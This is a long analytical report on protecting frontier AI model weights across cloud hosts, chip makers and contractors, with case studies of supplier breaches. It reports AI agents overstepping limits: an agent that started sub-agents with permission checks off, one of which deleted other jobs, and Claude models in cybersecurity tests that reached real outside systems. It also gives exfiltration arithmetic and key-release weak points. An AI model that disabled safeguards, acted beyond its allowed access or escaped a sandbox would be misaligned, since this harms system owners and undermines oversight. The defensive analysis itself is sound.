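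Anthropic recommends that the whole industry adopt stronger security, "roughly in line with RAND SL4", for models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons and for those that could dramatically speed up AI research. The company says it cannot commit to this alone, because if a careful developer paused, less careful ones would set the pace. RAND's SL4 bars all third parties from accessing the weights, so Anthropic would have to change how it uses hosts to adopt it.

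Under the recommendation, companies that accept a credible safety regime for the whole industry would not have to be treated as threats to each other's weights. This applies directly to Habryka's scenario, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft all develop frontier models and such a regime could cover them. Anthropic would then no longer need to defend against its largest hosts. Uniform protection would be much easier to achieve, but only by trusting the companies with the best access to the weights.

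In its analysis *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, favoured honesty about what a company can do over commitments it won't follow in practice. GovAI also worried that other developers would use Anthropic's rewritten policy as an excuse to weaken their own promises, and noted that the new arrangements still rely largely on self-reporting. Anthropic commissions an outside review about once a year, but the reviewer checks whether the company followed its procedures, not whether the security works.

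According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the company explains how it complies with California's law and the EU Code of Practice in a Frontier Compliance Framework, which is separate from its voluntary policy. The Code's register of every place that stores unreleased weights therefore still covers hosts, regardless of what the voluntary policy leaves out. For the platforms that supply data workers, the system card mentions contract terms on workers' wellbeing and expectations about fair pay and safe workplaces. These protect the workers but do not prevent leaks of a model or its answers.

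### Anthropic's account of its own gaps

Under the new policy, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. It must then keep its practices consistent with the report, or track and report significant changes. In effect, Anthropic now describes its security in these reports rather than in the policy.

The second report, published on 14 August 2026, has an appendix on weight security. Anthropic's ASL-3 protections are designed to stop cybercriminal groups, hacktivists and corporate espionage, according to the security commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). They still don't cover sophisticated insiders or states that use new combinations of unknown flaws. Anthropic writes that no frontier developer, itself included, can yet keep these attackers out.

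Anthropic expects protecting its model weights to get harder, partly because it keeps adding computing from providers whose security is not equally mature. This comes close to conceding that its hosts do not all protect the weights equally well. They could all still meet the ASL-3 standard, with some far exceeding it. But the provider with the least mature security determines how safe the weights are, and the number of providers is growing.

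The other reasons concern attackers, who are becoming more capable because the models are improving faster than the defences. Stealing the weights also becomes more attractive as Anthropic makes it harder to misuse Claude or imitate it through the normal interface.

The appendix lists ten controls:

- limits on how much data can leave the network
- approval by two people for access to the weights
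- a list of approved programs, with all others blocked
- hardware security keys
- authorisation of each device
- restrictions on where cloud storage may be
- a fresh login every hour for the most powerful cloud accounts
- division of the network into separate parts
- central monitoring for unusual activity
- refusal of privileged operations from unapproved locations

Many of these controls should work much the same way for engineers in London and San Francisco. The rules on locations and storage even seem made for a company with many sites. The controls do less to protect the weights from a cloud host. The hourly login, for instance, restrains someone who reaches the weights through a cloud account, but the people who run the cloud may not need one. Two-person approval has the same weakness. Limits on outgoing data could still stop a host's employee from copying the weights out over the network,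 unless the employee also controlled the equipment that enforces those limits.

Anthropic has redacted caveats to six of the ten controls, and the public version of its report doesn't show which six. It has good reason to withhold them, since a thief could use them to find weak points. The policy requires Anthropic to share the full report with at least 200 employees, so people inside the company can object if the public version is misleading. But a customer or regulator who reads only the public version can't tell whether the caveats are trivial or concern an entire host.

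Monitoring is uneven inside the company too. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes an incident in which an employee whose AI use was not logged gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started further agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted a large number of other jobs. Anthropic found out because the jobs were missing. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. The company has since added controls that would very likely have blocked the agents, but its after-the-fact monitoring still doesn't cover all employees or all activity on sensitive clusters.

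The report's findings on contractors are more damaging. For 11 months, until April 2026, Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons did not block anything on the platforms where outside workers rate its models. About 50,000 people, vetted only by the vendors, used these platforms. The fault also stopped the system from recording what the filters would have caught. Anthropic later searched the conversations it had kept and found no evidence of worrying misuse.

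This was a failure to control the use of a model, and no weights were involved, but it shows how such a gap can escape notice. Anthropic's promise applied to contractors, but the people assessing the risk had left out the systems that contractors use. The company's first risk report, in February, "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", Anthropic wrote in a passage quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic concluded that there was "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

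Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public goals that the company describes as targets rather than firm commitments. The main security goal, due by 1 July 2027, is based on the idea that security depends on "the strength of the weakest link", but the company aims to complete "a strong majority" of its listed improvements. If the weakest link decides the outcome, finishing most of the list may achieve little, because the unfinished items could include the one that a thief would use.

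In October 2026, Anthropic added goals for the physical security of data centres and the security of the machines in them. It said these goals matter more as it builds its own data centres and rents more "bare-metal" machines, on which the customer controls all the software. For such sites, Anthropic can no longer rely on a large cloud company's guards and engineers, and has to meet the same standard itself.

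The company has also changed its mind about isolated networks, which RAND requires at its higher security levels. In May, it doubted that they were feasible within one to two years. By October, it had built prototypes to measure how much they slowed work, and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It had put little effort into the physical security these networks would need.

### The December 2026 assessments

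On 4 December 2026, the *Financial Times* reported on security reviews that found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to hackers working for China and other states. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports that two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below level 3 of RAND's five security levels. *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the same rating, but *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) puts both companies below level 3. The difference matters because level 3 is the lowest level meant to stop a criminal syndicate or an insider.

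Anthropic objected that RAND had made its assessments without access to the company's internal systems. This is a fair reason to doubt the exact rating. An outsider can miss a strong control that the company keeps secret or a serious weakness, so the true level could be higher or lower. The objection does little to weaken the main finding, because Anthropic itself had written in August that it could not stop the most capable states.

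The rating is also compatible with Anthropic meeting its own standard, because ASL-3 and RAND's level 3 come from different scales. RAND's level covers insiders, while Anthropic's standard excludes those with the most access. A developer could therefore fully meet ASL-3 and still be below RAND's level 3, and the gap widens as it counts more host staff as excluded insiders.

An actual break-in provides some evidence about OpenAI's security. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) reported that researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, got into the company's systems in September 2026 with the help of an Anthropic model. The weights should be behind further barriers, so access to the systems does not by itself mean access to the weights. But the team had three people, making it much smaller than the groups that level 3 is meant to stop.

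A single rating for a whole company can't show where its security is weak. One developer might reach level 3 in its own offices but fall short at one cloud host. Another might protect its data centres well but leave a contractor's login exposed. Both could be rated "just below level 3", although the first would have to renegotiate a contract and the second could fix the problem itself.

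## How can weights be protected on hardware that another company owns?

A computer has to decrypt a large model's weights before running it, because methods for calculating with encrypted numbers are not yet practical for a model that size, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by Anthropic and the AI security company Pattern Labs. On an ordinary server, the host can read the decrypted weights because it "can read anything in host memory", according to *Security Model*, the documentation for a protected hosting service from the Canadian developer Cohere.

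Confidential computing is meant to protect weights on hardware that another company owns. The hardware sets aside a protected area that even the machine's operating system cannot read. A chip sends the developer proof of what is running there, and the developer releases the key to the weights only after receiving that proof. Nvidia, which sells chips with this feature, calls theft by the owner of the infrastructure the biggest risk for companies that supply models. If the feature works as intended, the host's staff can't read the weights, so it matters much less whether they count as insiders.

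### Six steps from storage to a running model

Designs vary, but most follow the same sequence, and at every step there is somebody the developer still has to trust.

1. *Encryption in storage.* The developer encrypts the weights on its own systems and sends the host only the encrypted file. The host's staff can copy or delete the file but can't run it. The developer still has to trust the encryption method and its own housekeeping, because a readable copy on a backup or a training server would defeat the other five steps. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest destroying the readable copy once the encrypted one exists, or training the model inside a protected area in the first place.

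2. *A key that the developer controls.* The developer puts the key into a key management service, which uses it only for requests that meet set rules. Engineers then don't need to know the key, so they can't leak it. But anyone who can edit the rules can give themselves permission to decrypt the weights. The developer has to trust the service's administrators and whoever owns the machine it runs on.

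3. *Attestation.* On the host's machine, a program called a loader starts inside the protected area. The hardware calculates a fingerprint of the loader and of the software beneath it, and signs a statement containing these fingerprints. The developer has to trust the chip maker and the chip's firmware (its built-in software), because a thief who stole the signing key could forge a statement for a machine with no protection. It also has to trust the loader. A host that compiled the loader could have added a way to leak the weights, so one safeguard is for each company to compile the same source code and check that the results are identical.

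4. *Release of the key.* The key management service compares the fingerprints with a list of approved versions. If they match, it encrypts the key so that only this protected area can open it, and sends it. The developer has to trust whoever maintains the list. If a retired loader with a known security flaw stays on it, an attacker can start the old version and receive the key.

5. *Decryption in protected memory.* The loader decrypts the weights and runs the model. The host's administrators can't read this memory with their normal tools. The developer still has to trust the chip's isolation, the code that runs the model and the security of the building, since the protection is much weaker against somebody who can open the machine.

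6. *Logging.* The key management service records each use of the key, and the developer compares the record with the machines it meant to start. The log has to be out of the host's reach, and somebody has to read it. It can't show what happened to the weights after the key arrived. For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the service offline except when a machine needs the key.

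The host can still switch the machine off, block its network or refuse to start it, as Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model* acknowledges. Nvidia also lists threats that its design does not cover, including faults in the software that runs the model, a compromised administrator of the key service, physical attacks and side channels (clues such as timing or power use that let an attacker work out secret data).

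### Where to keep the key

The easiest place to keep the key is the host's own key management service, which may already recognise the host's protected areas. But this is the worst place if the developer wants to keep the host out, because the host then has both the encrypted file and the machines that hold the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that the host could bypass the key's access rules and decrypt the weights. An outsider who took over the developer's administrator account at that cloud could also decrypt them by editing those rules.

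A developer can instead run the service on its own machines. If it uses several hosts, it can also apply the same rules, approval list and log to all of them through one service. This is the part of the arrangement that comes closest to identical controls. But a fault in the service could stop the model from starting anywhere, and a thief who got into it could unlock the copies at every host. The service also has to check statements from several kinds of hardware, and a mistake in checking one kind could send the key to a fake machine.

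The strictest option is to generate the key inside the protected area and never let it leave. RAND's SL4 and SL5 effectively require this, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic. This is awkward because some protected areas have no permanent storage, so engineers may have to keep one running all the time to avoid losing the key.

### Attackers who can touch the machine

In 2025, several groups of university researchers reported that they had defeated protected-memory designs from Intel and AMD by attaching inexpensive equipment to a server. One group also showed that secrets taken from a server's main processor could undermine the attestation of Nvidia's AI chips. The attacks required physical access, and Intel and AMD responded that they had not designed the products to stop physical attacks of this kind.

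That answer is reasonable for most customers, who have more to fear from a remote hacker than from somebody opening the server, but it is less helpful to a developer that wants protection from the host, because the host controls the building. In one version of Habryka's scenario, a senior executive at a cloud company goes to a server and manipulates the hardware to copy Claude's weights. The chip makers do not claim to protect against this kind of attacker.

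RAND's two highest levels are stricter. As Pattern Labs and Anthropic summarise them, the protected area must resist physical attack, and the code inside it must be specified in advance, audited and signed. Nvidia says its design doesn't meet the physical attack requirement by itself, so the developer would also need locked cages, cameras, tamper detection and guards it trusts. It can demand these in a building it leases whole, but probably not in an ordinary cloud region shared with thousands of other customers.

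In *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024), OpenAI called for weights that only authorised chips could decrypt and that unauthorised cloud engineers and data-centre technicians could not reach. It also wanted research into remote "kill switches" that would isolate a data centre or wipe its data after a break-in. It described confidential computing on AI chips as "nascent" and expected it to have flaws, because older versions on ordinary processors had had them.

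The technology has improved since, but outsiders still have trouble checking it. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a 2026 academic study of Nvidia's design, calls the design a major step forward. It also found that the design secures the bulk of the data but not always the information around it, and that Nvidia's proprietary components make the system hard to analyse. A developer that relies on attestation is therefore trusting a chip maker whose work it can only partly inspect, instead of the host's administrators.

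### Limits on outgoing data

The developer can also limit the speed of outgoing connections to slow down a thief who has reached the decrypted weights. A model with a trillion parameters takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits, and can be copied out in about 27 minutes at 10 gigabits per second. At 10 megabits per second, the same copy takes about 18.5 days.

Suppose five hosts run this model. Four apply the 10-megabit limit, and the fifth leaves its 10-gigabit connection open. A thief could copy the weights from the fifth in 27 minutes. If the developer persuaded the other four to tighten their limits to 1 megabit, copying the weights from one of them would take about six months, but a thief who could choose among the hosts would still need only 27 minutes.

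Even if all five hosts apply the limit, a thief with access to all of them could copy a different fifth of the file from each and finish in under four days. The thief could also shrink the file first. Storing each number in 4 bits instead of 16 makes the model somewhat worse but cuts the copying time at a single host from 18.5 days to less than five.

The extra time helps only if somebody notices the transfer before it ends. The fault in Anthropic's filters on its contractor platforms went unnoticed for 11 months, so 18 days is a short time unless an automatic alarm goes off.

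The limit also has to be high enough to serve customers. At about four bytes per token, 10 megabits per second carries roughly 310,000 tokens a second, enough for about 6,000 people who each receive 50 tokens a second. A site that serves a million people at once would need 1.6 gigabits per second, and at that speed a thief could copy out the file in under three hours. The developer has to limit each group of machines separately and monitor the total, because one generous limit for the whole site would give a thief most of the bandwidth they need.

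The strict limit would also make the developer wait 18 days to move the model between data centres. To avoid this delay, the developer can allow a faster route for encrypted copies and keep the limit on anything that leaves the protected area. The faster route is safe only while the encryption is secure.

A host that owns the network equipment may be able to raise or bypass the data limit, and a person who can open the machine might not need the network to take the weights. Confidential computing and data limits therefore both depend on the security of the building.

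### What each company's chips support

A developer can follow the six steps only on AI chips that support them. The chips that Anthropic uses from Amazon, Google and Nvidia each have a different security design, as elsiejang1 points out in the newsletter essay *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*.

Nvidia has gone furthest. Its Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin chips all support confidential computing, according to its *Confidential AI Solutions* page, but the support differs by generation. Its August 2025 release notes (Nvidia, 2025) listed protection for a single Blackwell chip and a separate mode for eight Hopper chips together. A 2-terabyte model has to be spread over more than ten Blackwell B200s, which each have less than 200 gigabytes of memory, so protecting one chip at a time isn't enough.

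Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin NVL72 is the first system to protect a whole rack, according to VentureBeat. It encrypts the connections between 72 AI chips and 36 ordinary processors. A developer whose hosts have a mix of old and new Nvidia machines will therefore have protection that varies from host to host.

Nvidia says protected systems run at "up to 98%" of the speed of unprotected ones, a loss of at least 2 percent. Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on computing in one quarter, and 2 percent of that would be $112 million, though the real figure would differ because much of that computing runs on chips that Nvidia doesn't make. A host or developer under pressure to cut costs therefore has a reason to leave the protection off.

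Amazon's protections start at the server rather than the AI chip. Its Nitro System, the hardware and software underneath its cloud servers, is designed to prevent Amazon's own operators from accessing them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that Amazon commits to this in its service terms and that the security firm NCC Group reviewed the design in 2023. Amazon's Trainium servers also use Nitro.

If an AI chip has no such protection, engineers can attach it to a protected area on the server's main processor. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this approach "not airtight" because the data travels to the chip unencrypted.

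Google's TPUs did not yet support confidential computing when elsiejang1 surveyed them. In November 2025, Google announced Private AI Compute, which runs its Gemini models on TPUs in a hardened environment to keep users' data private, even from Google. Google built it for its own models, so another developer would need something similar for its weights, with a key that Google doesn't hold.

| Chips | Documented protection | Whom the developer still has to trust |
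|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Hopper and Blackwell | Protected memory and attestation on the chip; the number of chips covered depends on the model and software version | Nvidia, and whoever guards the building |
| Nvidia Vera Rubin NVL72 | The same, across a rack of 72 chips and the links between them | Nvidia, and whoever guards the building |
| Amazon Trainium | A server designed to keep Amazon's operators out | Amazon, as both chip maker and host |
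| Google TPU | No general confidential computing for outside developers, by elsiejang1's account | Google, as both chip maker and host |

A developer that uses all three kinds of chip therefore can't apply identical controls to them. It can still aim for equally strong protection, for example by putting stricter physical security and tighter data limits around chips that lack protection of their own. But there is no common measure for comparing a signed statement from an Nvidia chip with a contractual promise from Amazon. The companies that make Trainium and TPUs also host them, so the developer loses the independent check that Nvidia provides in another company's data centre.

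### What is in use

Hosts and chip makers have mostly published descriptions of products for sale, and it is much harder to find out which frontier models run on them. Nvidia launched a product called Confidential Bare Metal on 21 October 2026, according to the Chinese outlet Jiemian News. It lets a developer control all the software on a rented machine while preventing the machine's owner from accessing the weights. This suits Anthropic's plans well, because the company is renting more bare-metal machines.

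Google Cloud is extending its support for Nvidia's confidential computing to servers with 72 Blackwell chips, and Jiemian News also lists Microsoft Azure, CoreWeave, Nebius and Nscale as hosts that support it. Azure and Nscale supply Anthropic. SpaceX and Lambda also supply Anthropic but aren't on the list, although they may offer the feature without having announced it.

Cohere plans to add the bare-metal version to its hosting service. Nvidia says SpaceXAI and the computer maker Dell use its technology to protect model weights on customers' own premises. Nvidia has published a standard design for such sites, last updated in June 2026. In the introduction, it promises that the developer keeps exclusive control of the weights while the customer controls the data. If that holds, the same six steps could apply in a bank's server room as in a cloud region, with the bank as the host.

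Anthropic has been more cautious about its own use. When it announced the design guide in *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, it said it was "researching and building" the technology, which falls short of having it at every host. The LessWrong essay *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* estimates a chance of about 70 percent that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch services built on these methods by the middle of 2027. Such services mainly offer users privacy, but the same hardware can protect a developer's weights. Because customers will pay for privacy, developers may build these protections sooner than they would for security alone.

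### When a large host fails

The theft of a Microsoft signing key in 2023 is a good reason to doubt that a big cloud company is competent enough to be trusted without these protections. That spring, hackers whom the US government linked to China used the stolen key to forge login tokens, which a service accepts as proof that someone has already signed in. They read email at 22 organisations, including the email of Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, and took about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone.

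In April 2024, the US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts, reported that Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and was years late in retiring it. Microsoft's staff replaced such keys by hand until 2021, when they stopped after the process caused an outage. No automatic alert warned them about old keys. The key was for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's software let it open business and government accounts too.

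Microsoft still didn't know how the hackers had got the key. The Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable, called Microsoft's security culture inadequate and found that other large cloud companies had controls that Microsoft lacked. Security can therefore differ a good deal between hosts of similar size and reputation, in ways that customers can't see.

Some of the findings describe problems that any company with many sites could have. In 2021, Microsoft let a laptop from a newly acquired company onto its network without noticing that hackers had compromised it. The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the theft, with the help of detailed logs that Microsoft charged extra for. A developer that accepts each cloud's standard logging could notice a theft at one host and miss the same theft at another.

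The hackers took email rather than model weights. But if the host's key service accepted a forged login for a developer's cloud administrator, the intruder could change the rules and decrypt the weights. If the developer ran the key service itself and released keys only after attestation, the same forged login would get the intruder only an encrypted file. By 2025, Microsoft had moved the service that signs consumer logins onto confidential-computing machines, so it now guards its own keys with the same technology.

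### Changing the encryption at every host

These protections all depend on cryptography that remains hard to break. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They didn't name the affected algorithms and said there was no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics and are designed to withstand future quantum computers.

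Both companies are moving their own systems to these standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now, and will finish critical systems earlier. They have also tightened security around their most capable models.

The post-quantum standards replace the methods that computers use to agree on secret keys and to sign messages. A host's machine relies on these methods when it opens a secure connection, signs an attestation statement or receives the key that decrypts the weights. An attacker who could forge the attestation signature could use a fake machine to get the key. The weights file is usually encrypted with a different kind of method, which the new standards don't replace, but this encryption offers little protection if an attacker can intercept the key on its way to the machine.

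Pattern Labs and Anthropic had already warned of a slower version of this attack, "harvest now, decrypt later", in which a thief copies the encrypted weights today and keeps them until somebody finds a way to decrypt them. A switch in 2027 can't protect a file stolen in 2026, particularly if the thief also recorded the exchange that delivered its key. The model will be old by then and worth less to a competitor, but its age matters much less if it can help someone make a biological weapon. Encrypted copies therefore need guarding too, and the faster route for moving them between data centres is riskier than it looks.

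A developer can't make this switch alone, because both ends of a connection have to support the new method. If the key service keeps accepting the old method because one host hasn't switched, an attacker can pretend to be that host. Attestation is harder to update than ordinary software because the signing key may be built into the chip. Some older machines might need new hardware, which only the chip maker can supply and the host would have to install.

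The hosts support the change but haven't committed to the same date. In a joint statement on 2 December, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle joined Anthropic, OpenAI and two other companies in backing a faster move, but they gave no deadline. Earlier in 2026, Google's target was 2029, according to quantum.security, and Google wrote in *The quantum era is coming. Are we ready to secure it?* that it had begun using the new methods in its own infrastructure. Google may well bring its date forward after the December findings. SpaceX, Nscale and Lambda did not sign the statement.

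If a host isn't ready by mid-2027, the developer can remove its weights from that host or record an exception with an end date. Removing them would be safer, but a developer that is short of computing power may find it very hard to give up a whole data centre because of its encryption.

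## What do breaches at contractors and suppliers show?

Encryption can keep a host's technicians away from the weights, but it doesn't stop a contractor who logs in with a valid account. Between November 2025 and July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic dealt with four security failures at their suppliers. Two cases from outside AI show how far such failures can spread and how little an attacker needs to cause one. Nobody has reported stolen weights in any of these six cases, but they are the best public evidence of where a developer's protection weakens when another company does the work.

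### Mythos Preview

Anthropic considered Claude Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release because it is so good at finding software flaws. On 7 April 2026, the company announced that it would offer the model to a limited group, including Apple, Amazon, Microsoft and about 40 other organisations, to test and secure their own systems. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day of the announcement.

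Bloomberg relied on documents and one person familiar with the matter, who also provided screenshots and a live demonstration. According to this person, as reported in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), the group used the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. The group located Mythos with the help of information from a breach at Mercor, a data-labelling firm. It reportedly avoided using the model for cyberattacks to escape detection, and the source claimed that the group could also access other unreleased models.

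At first, Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It had no indication that the activity had gone beyond the vendor or affected its own systems.

Anthropic published the outcome in its August risk report. According to The Next Web, an outside tip in April led the company to find that a few people working for data-labelling vendors had used a security flaw to get an API key, a code that lets a program use a model. They used the key to access models their work didn't require, including Mythos Preview. The access route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them Mythos could be used without the filters that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day. Nobody took weights, reached customer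 data or breached the company's core networks.

The two accounts probably describe the same incident, since the month, the model and the use of contractors match. They differ on how the group got in. Bloomberg's source described one contractor's credentials, while Anthropic described several contractors and a flaw. Anthropic's finding that the contractors used several models partly supports the claim about other unreleased models. The link to Mercor comes from Bloomberg's source.

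Anthropic responded quickly, but only after someone outside the company alerted it. The vendors' hiring was also a weak barrier. According to The Next Web, Anthropic admitted that before April 2026, someone who wanted to misuse a model could probably have got a job at one of its vendors, for example as a paid tester of the model's safeguards.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, quotes David Lindner, security chief at the software company Contrast Security, who thought a leak was "bound to happen" because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. Lindner also concluded that China must already have gained access. This is a guess, but it is reasonable to plan for the possibility because a state has far more resources than an online forum.

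### Mercor

Mercor recruits specialists such as doctors, lawyers and programmers to write and grade training material for AI developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Like other data-labelling firms, it sees hints of its customers' training methods but doesn't need access to their weights.

At the end of March 2026, Mercor confirmed a security incident and said it was one of thousands of companies affected by the compromise of LiteLLM, a free program that connects other software to AI models. The harmful versions of LiteLLM were available for only a few hours. LiteLLM's maintainers traced the compromise to Trivy, a free security scanner they used to check their code.

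An extortion group claimed to have taken about four terabytes from Mercor, including source code and video interviews with job applicants. The group had an interest in exaggerating, but if the figure is right, the thieves copied twice as much data as a trillion-parameter model takes up. That is a reason not to rely on the size of the weights to prevent theft.

*Wired* reported in early April that Meta had paused its work with Mercor. OpenAI continued its projects while it investigated whether the breach had exposed its training data. There was no sign that anyone had reached a customer's weights. But if Bloomberg's source is right, the breach helped outsiders find one of Anthropic's most restricted models within about two weeks. A developer that prioritized supplier checks only by access to the weights would have ranked Mercor near the bottom.

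### Mixpanel

OpenAI used Mixpanel, an analytics company, to study how programmers used the website where they manage their accounts. On 9 November 2025, Mixpanel learned that an intruder had copied some of its customers' data after a campaign of fraudulent text messages. The copied OpenAI data included names, email addresses, approximate locations and account identifiers. It did not include passwords, API keys or conversations, and Mixpanel had no access to model weights.

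Mixpanel gave OpenAI the affected data on 25 November, 16 days after discovering the theft, and OpenAI told the public the next day. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel, began a wider review of its vendors and said it would raise its security requirements for all of them. It also warned customers that criminals might use the stolen data to write convincing fake messages.

OpenAI could drop Mixpanel at once because it doesn't need an analytics company to run its models. Few developers could drop a host that supplies much of their computing power as quickly, so the threat of ending the contract is weakest against the suppliers that hold the weights. A developer that learned of a breach at its host after the same 16 days could do very little about a stolen copy of the weights.

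### Anthropic and Irregular

The contractor Irregular tests unreleased models for several developers by giving them simulated computer networks to break into. For these tests, Anthropic removes the filters that normally block cyberattacks, to measure everything the model can do. The barrier around the test machines is therefore the main safeguard.

Anthropic had instructed Claude that it had no internet access, but the machines were connected. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies. Neither company had properly checked the connection before the tests or reviewed the records thoroughly enough to notice it afterwards.

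Claude models broke into the real systems of several outside organisations. In the worst case Anthropic disclosed in July, they reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data. The test machines' open connection didn't put the weights at risk, because those machines had no access to Anthropic's sensitive internal systems.

The earliest known incident happened in January 2026. Anthropic began its review about six months later, on 23 July, because OpenAI had just disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), the two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached hadn't noticed anything either.

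Even then, the first search was incomplete. Anthropic examined 141,006 test runs and found three incidents. In a letter to Anthropic, the office of Rep. Casar, a Texas congressman, said the company had not fully answered whether there were others. In August, Anthropic found another, the January incident, in a set of records that its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

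Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says the same problem affected a few of its customers. CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* names OpenAI's models as well as Anthropic's. The incidents were hard to spot because Irregular usually has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations, and they occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the advanced ones. Irregular also argues that realistic tests sometimes need internet access. This may explain why two competent companies understood the same set-up differently. Irregular now plans to document each test's set-up and assumptions and agree them with the customer.

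Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models. Before resuming them, it asked every organisation that tests such models with reduced safeguards to commit to a common set of practices, described in its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Test machines should have no internet access by default, and testers should verify this before every evaluation. Testers should also keep API keys outside the test environment, state which systems the model may interact with, and monitor each run so that they can stop it. Anthropic says it follows the same practices, so they serve as a shared baseline for the developer and this one kind of supplier.

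Anthropic had been tightening its own security since early April. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, reduced the number of accounts with standing access to systems that contain weights, and set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. Most of this work came before the July discovery. Anthropic concedes, "What this work missed was evaluations—and third-party evaluations above all." The company had therefore applied the right control to its own machines, while a partner's machines ran its unreleased models with an open connection.

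### SolarWinds and Coinbase

The software company SolarWinds sells Orion, a program that monitors an organisation's network and often has extensive access to it. Hackers whom the US government later linked to Russia's foreign intelligence service got into the company and hid malicious code in Orion's updates. SolarWinds signed the updates as genuine and began distributing them in March 2020. Up to 18,000 customers installed them, and the hackers then broke into about 100 companies and nine US federal agencies.

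They read government email, viewed some of Microsoft's source code and took the tools the security firm FireEye used to test its clients' defences. FireEye discovered the operation in December 2020 while investigating a break-in to its own systems, about nine months after the first harmful update. The US government ordered its civilian agencies to disconnect Orion, and in 2021 a presidential order set new security rules for companies that sell software to the government. SolarWinds began building each release in several separate environments and comparing the results. Public accounts of the operation don't mention AI model weights.

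Identical controls at each of a developer's sites would all have failed in the same way. A list of approved programs doesn't help when the harmful program is on the list, and if every office and host runs the same monitoring tool, one bad update reaches them all. Restricting outgoing traffic would have worked better. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, later agreed that a firewall blocking all outgoing connections from the Orion servers would have neutralised the malicious code.

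The attack on Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange, needed much less skill. Criminals bribed overseas customer-support workers to copy customer records that the workers could already see in their jobs. Some worked in India for TaskUs, an outsourcing company. The criminals obtained names, addresses, images of identity documents and partial Social Security numbers, and used them to impersonate Coinbase and trick customers into sending money. The breach affected 69,461 people.

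The Coinbase breach began in late December 2024. Over the following months, Coinbase's monitoring caught some of the workers involved, and the company dismissed them. It recognised the wider campaign only on 11 May 2025, when the criminals demanded $20 million. Coinbase refused to pay and offered the same sum as a reward for information. It also tightened its controls, announced a new support centre in the United States and estimated the total cost at $180 million to $400 million.

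Coinbase gave support workers no access to passwords or to the private keys that control customers' money. The breach involved no AI weights, but a developer that keeps contractors away from its weights still faces the same danger, that criminals will use what contractors know to deceive someone with more access.

Reuters reported that a TaskUs employee was caught photographing her work screen with her phone. Photographs can capture customer records or a training method that fits in a few lines of code, but they are useless for stealing weights. At 200 photographs a day, with 5,000 characters in each, a thief would need more than 5,000 years to copy two terabytes. A bribed contractor is therefore a serious threat to the weights only if the contractor's account can move large files or give access to another account that can.

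### What recurs

| Case | How long it lasted | How the failure came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Several weeks, about two of them with Mythos in reach | An outside tip |
| Mercor | A few hours for the harmful versions of LiteLLM | An outside programmer noticed them |
| Mixpanel | 16 days from discovery until OpenAI received the affected data | Mixpanel told OpenAI |
| Irregular | About six months | A review that followed another developer's disclosure |
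| SolarWinds | About nine months after the first harmful update | A customer investigating its own break-in |
| Coinbase | Four and a half months | A demand for money, after monitoring had caught some workers |

In most of these cases, the company with the most to lose learned of the problem from someone else. That is tolerable when an intruder has only gained access to a running model, because the developer can then cancel the login or key, but canceling access does not help once the weights have been stolen.

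Attackers often used legitimately granted access. The forum group had a contractor's credentials, if Bloomberg's source is right, and the bribed workers at TaskUs used their own accounts. Orion's customers trusted SolarWinds' updates. Stronger passwords would have helped little in these cases. Limiting what each account or program could reach would have helped more, especially with the contractors who used models outside their assigned work.

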